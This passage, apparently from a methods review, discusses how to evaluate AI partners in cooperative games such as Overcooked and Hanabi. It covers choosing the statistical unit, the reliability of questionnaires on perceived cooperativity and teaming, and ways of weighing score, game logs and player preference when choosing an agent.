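In this example, six rounds from each of 15 people are about as informative as one round from each of 60. But if each of the 15 played 100 rounds, a researcher who treated the rounds as independent would think the result was three times as precise as it was. The 15 people could all have been unusually well suited to agent A, and the researcher could not discover this by running more rounds with the same people.

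Fukushima and colleagues show how much this can matter in real data. They calculated 95% intervals for the convention gap in several ways, by treating games, players or groups of players as the independent units:

| Independent unit | Human pairs | People with AI partners | AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 25.3 to 27.0 | 15.7 to 17.1 | −0.8 to −0.5 |
| Player | 24.5 to 27.8 | 15.0 to 17.8 | −2.2 to 0.2 |
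| Group of players linked by shared games | 23.1 to 29.2 | – | – |

The intervals for people become roughly twice as wide when the unit of analysis is the player rather than the game. The interval for human pairs almost doubles again when the unit is the group, because two people who play together also influence each other's results. The large gaps for people remain clear whichever unit is used, but the small negative gap for AI pairs does not, since the simulated games came from only seven agents.

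Strouse and colleagues included a random effect for each participant in their statistical tests. This single adjustment per person accounts for people who score well with every partner, but not for people who do especially well with one particular partner. They calculated the error bars in their charts over rounds, which probably makes the averages look more certain than they are.

The study's main results would remain significant under a stricter test. People played about four rounds with each agent, so in the worst case, where those rounds count as a single observation, the correct t values are half the published ones. The fictitious co-play agent's smallest lead in soups over an agent trained by another method would then have a t value of 3.9 instead of 7.8, still well above the significance threshold of about 2.

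### Two questionnaires and what they reveal about one question

Many studies measure players' preferences with a single question, or with a few statements that the researchers wrote themselves. In April 2026, Attig and colleagues published two questionnaires that they had tested on 409 people in three studies. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi; in the second, 182 people checked facts with versions of a chatbot; and in the third, 133 electric car drivers rated a trip planner.

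The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how capable and cooperative a partner seemed. Its final version has 14 statements on points such as whether the partner was predictable and made its aims clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three about the team, three about the player's own contribution and three about the partner's. Players rate each statement from 1 to 6. The drivers did not fill in the Teaming Perception Scale because a trip planner is not really a teammate.

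These are the average ratings from the Hanabi study:

| | Human | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: the partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the player's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Teaming: all nine statements | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Both questionnaires clearly separated the learned agent from the other two partners. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers expected people to find the learned agent hard to understand, and it had trained only with the rule-based agent. The difference between the human and the rule-based agent was small on cooperativity (p = .021) and not significant on teaming.

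Players gave their own contribution almost the same rating with every partner. The researchers suspect that people tend to see themselves as cooperative whatever happens. In Hanabi, they also have little choice about cooperating. Including these self-ratings in the teaming average shrinks the difference between the human and the learned agent from about two points to 1.2.

#### How reliable is a single question?

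Researchers often measure a questionnaire's consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. If k statements have an average correlation of r with each other, alpha is approximately

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The cooperativity scale has an average alpha of 0.93. With 14 statements, this implies a typical correlation of about 0.49 between two statements. A single statement would therefore have a reliability of about 0.49, so roughly half of the variation in its answers would come from something other than the shared impression, such as its wording or chance. A study that used one statement would need very roughly twice as many people as a study that used all 14.

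Some statements also don't suit the game. One was that the partner realised the two players had different approaches to the goal. Answers to it were only weakly related to answers to the other statements, and players felt less confident in them, so the researchers dropped it. Two others were about putting the shared goal before one's own, which makes little sense in Hanabi because the players have no separate goals. Researchers who ask a single question can't discover this kind of problem from the answers. Attig and colleagues recommend a pilot study in which people also rate how confident they are in each answer.

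But neither of these questionnaires asks which partner someone would choose, so the validation doesn't show that a direct question about preference works badly. Adding statements about predictability won't necessarily help researchers learn whom players prefer. They could instead have the same person compare the same two partners twice, which would show how stable the preference is.

Longer questionnaires also don't guarantee that players judge each quality separately. In the Hanabi study, perceived cooperativity was strongly correlated with ratings of the team (0.76 to 0.83), even though the two scales come from different theories. Players answered both in one sitting, which may have made the answers more alike. Attig and colleagues have not yet compared the ratings with scores or error rates, so nobody knows how closely perceived cooperativity matches what happened in the games.

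### Combining score, log and preference

When the three kinds of evidence disagree, someone may still have to choose an agent. Take an invented kitchen in which a soup is worth 20 points:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 120 | 105 | 60 |
| Average liking, from 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Offered onions that the agent ignored | 80% | 15% | 50% |

People like agent B best, but they score 15 points more with agent A.

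#### Reporting the results separately

The safest method is to publish all three rows with their margins of error. Readers can then see that choosing B lowers the score by three quarters of a soup per game and that A often ignores the player's help. They can use this to choose the agent that suits their purpose.

Separate results are also easier to interpret because each measure shows something different. Fukushima and Puphal note that a drop in score after people swap partners shows that the old partners shared a convention, but not what it was. A log can help to identify it. The drawback is that separate results don't determine which agent to choose, and researchers can still draw attention to whichever row favours their own.

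#### Setting a minimum score

Researchers can also exclude agents that score too low and choose the best-liked of the rest. If the minimum is 90 points, A and B both qualify and researchers choose B, but if it is 110, only A qualifies.

The minimum therefore decides the result, so researchers should justify it and set it before they see the scores. One sensible minimum is the score a person can earn alone, since a partner that doesn't improve on this adds nothing. Researchers also need a rule for uncertain cases, such as when the minimum is 100 and B's true average could be anywhere from 95 to 115.

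This method suits tasks where a certain level of performance is enough. It works badly when extra points remain valuable, because with a minimum score of 90, B would still beat A even if A scored 300.

#### Weighting the results into one number

A single number makes ranking easy, but the result can depend on details that nobody meant to be important. A common method is to rescale each measure so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. Agent A then gets 1 for score and 0.4 for liking, while B gets 0.75 and 1. If score counts for 60% and liking for 40%, the totals are

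A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76

B: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85

B wins when the comparison includes agent C, which is worst on both score and liking. If the researchers leave C out, the scales change even though A and B have not. A then gets 1 for score and 0 for liking, B gets the reverse, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

Researchers can avoid this by deciding how many points one step of liking is worth. B is 1.5 steps ahead in liking and 15 points behind in score, so it wins if a step is worth more than 10 points (half a soup). This makes the disputed judgement visible to everyone, though the decision is still subjective.

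Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the team's results, the effects on the human and the quality of the collaboration separately, and weighting each according to the task. When people and AI work together in real time, they would give priority to smooth interaction. When the AI only advises, they would give more weight to whether the person knows when to overrule it.

They also warn researchers to check that a log measure captures what they think it does before training an AI to improve it. In the invented kitchen, adding the ignored onions to the total could also count the same problem twice, because ignoring them may already lower both the score and how much players like the agent. The log is more useful here for finding out what to change. If the designers taught agent A to pick up the onions that people offer, players might come to like it as much as B without giving up the 15 points.
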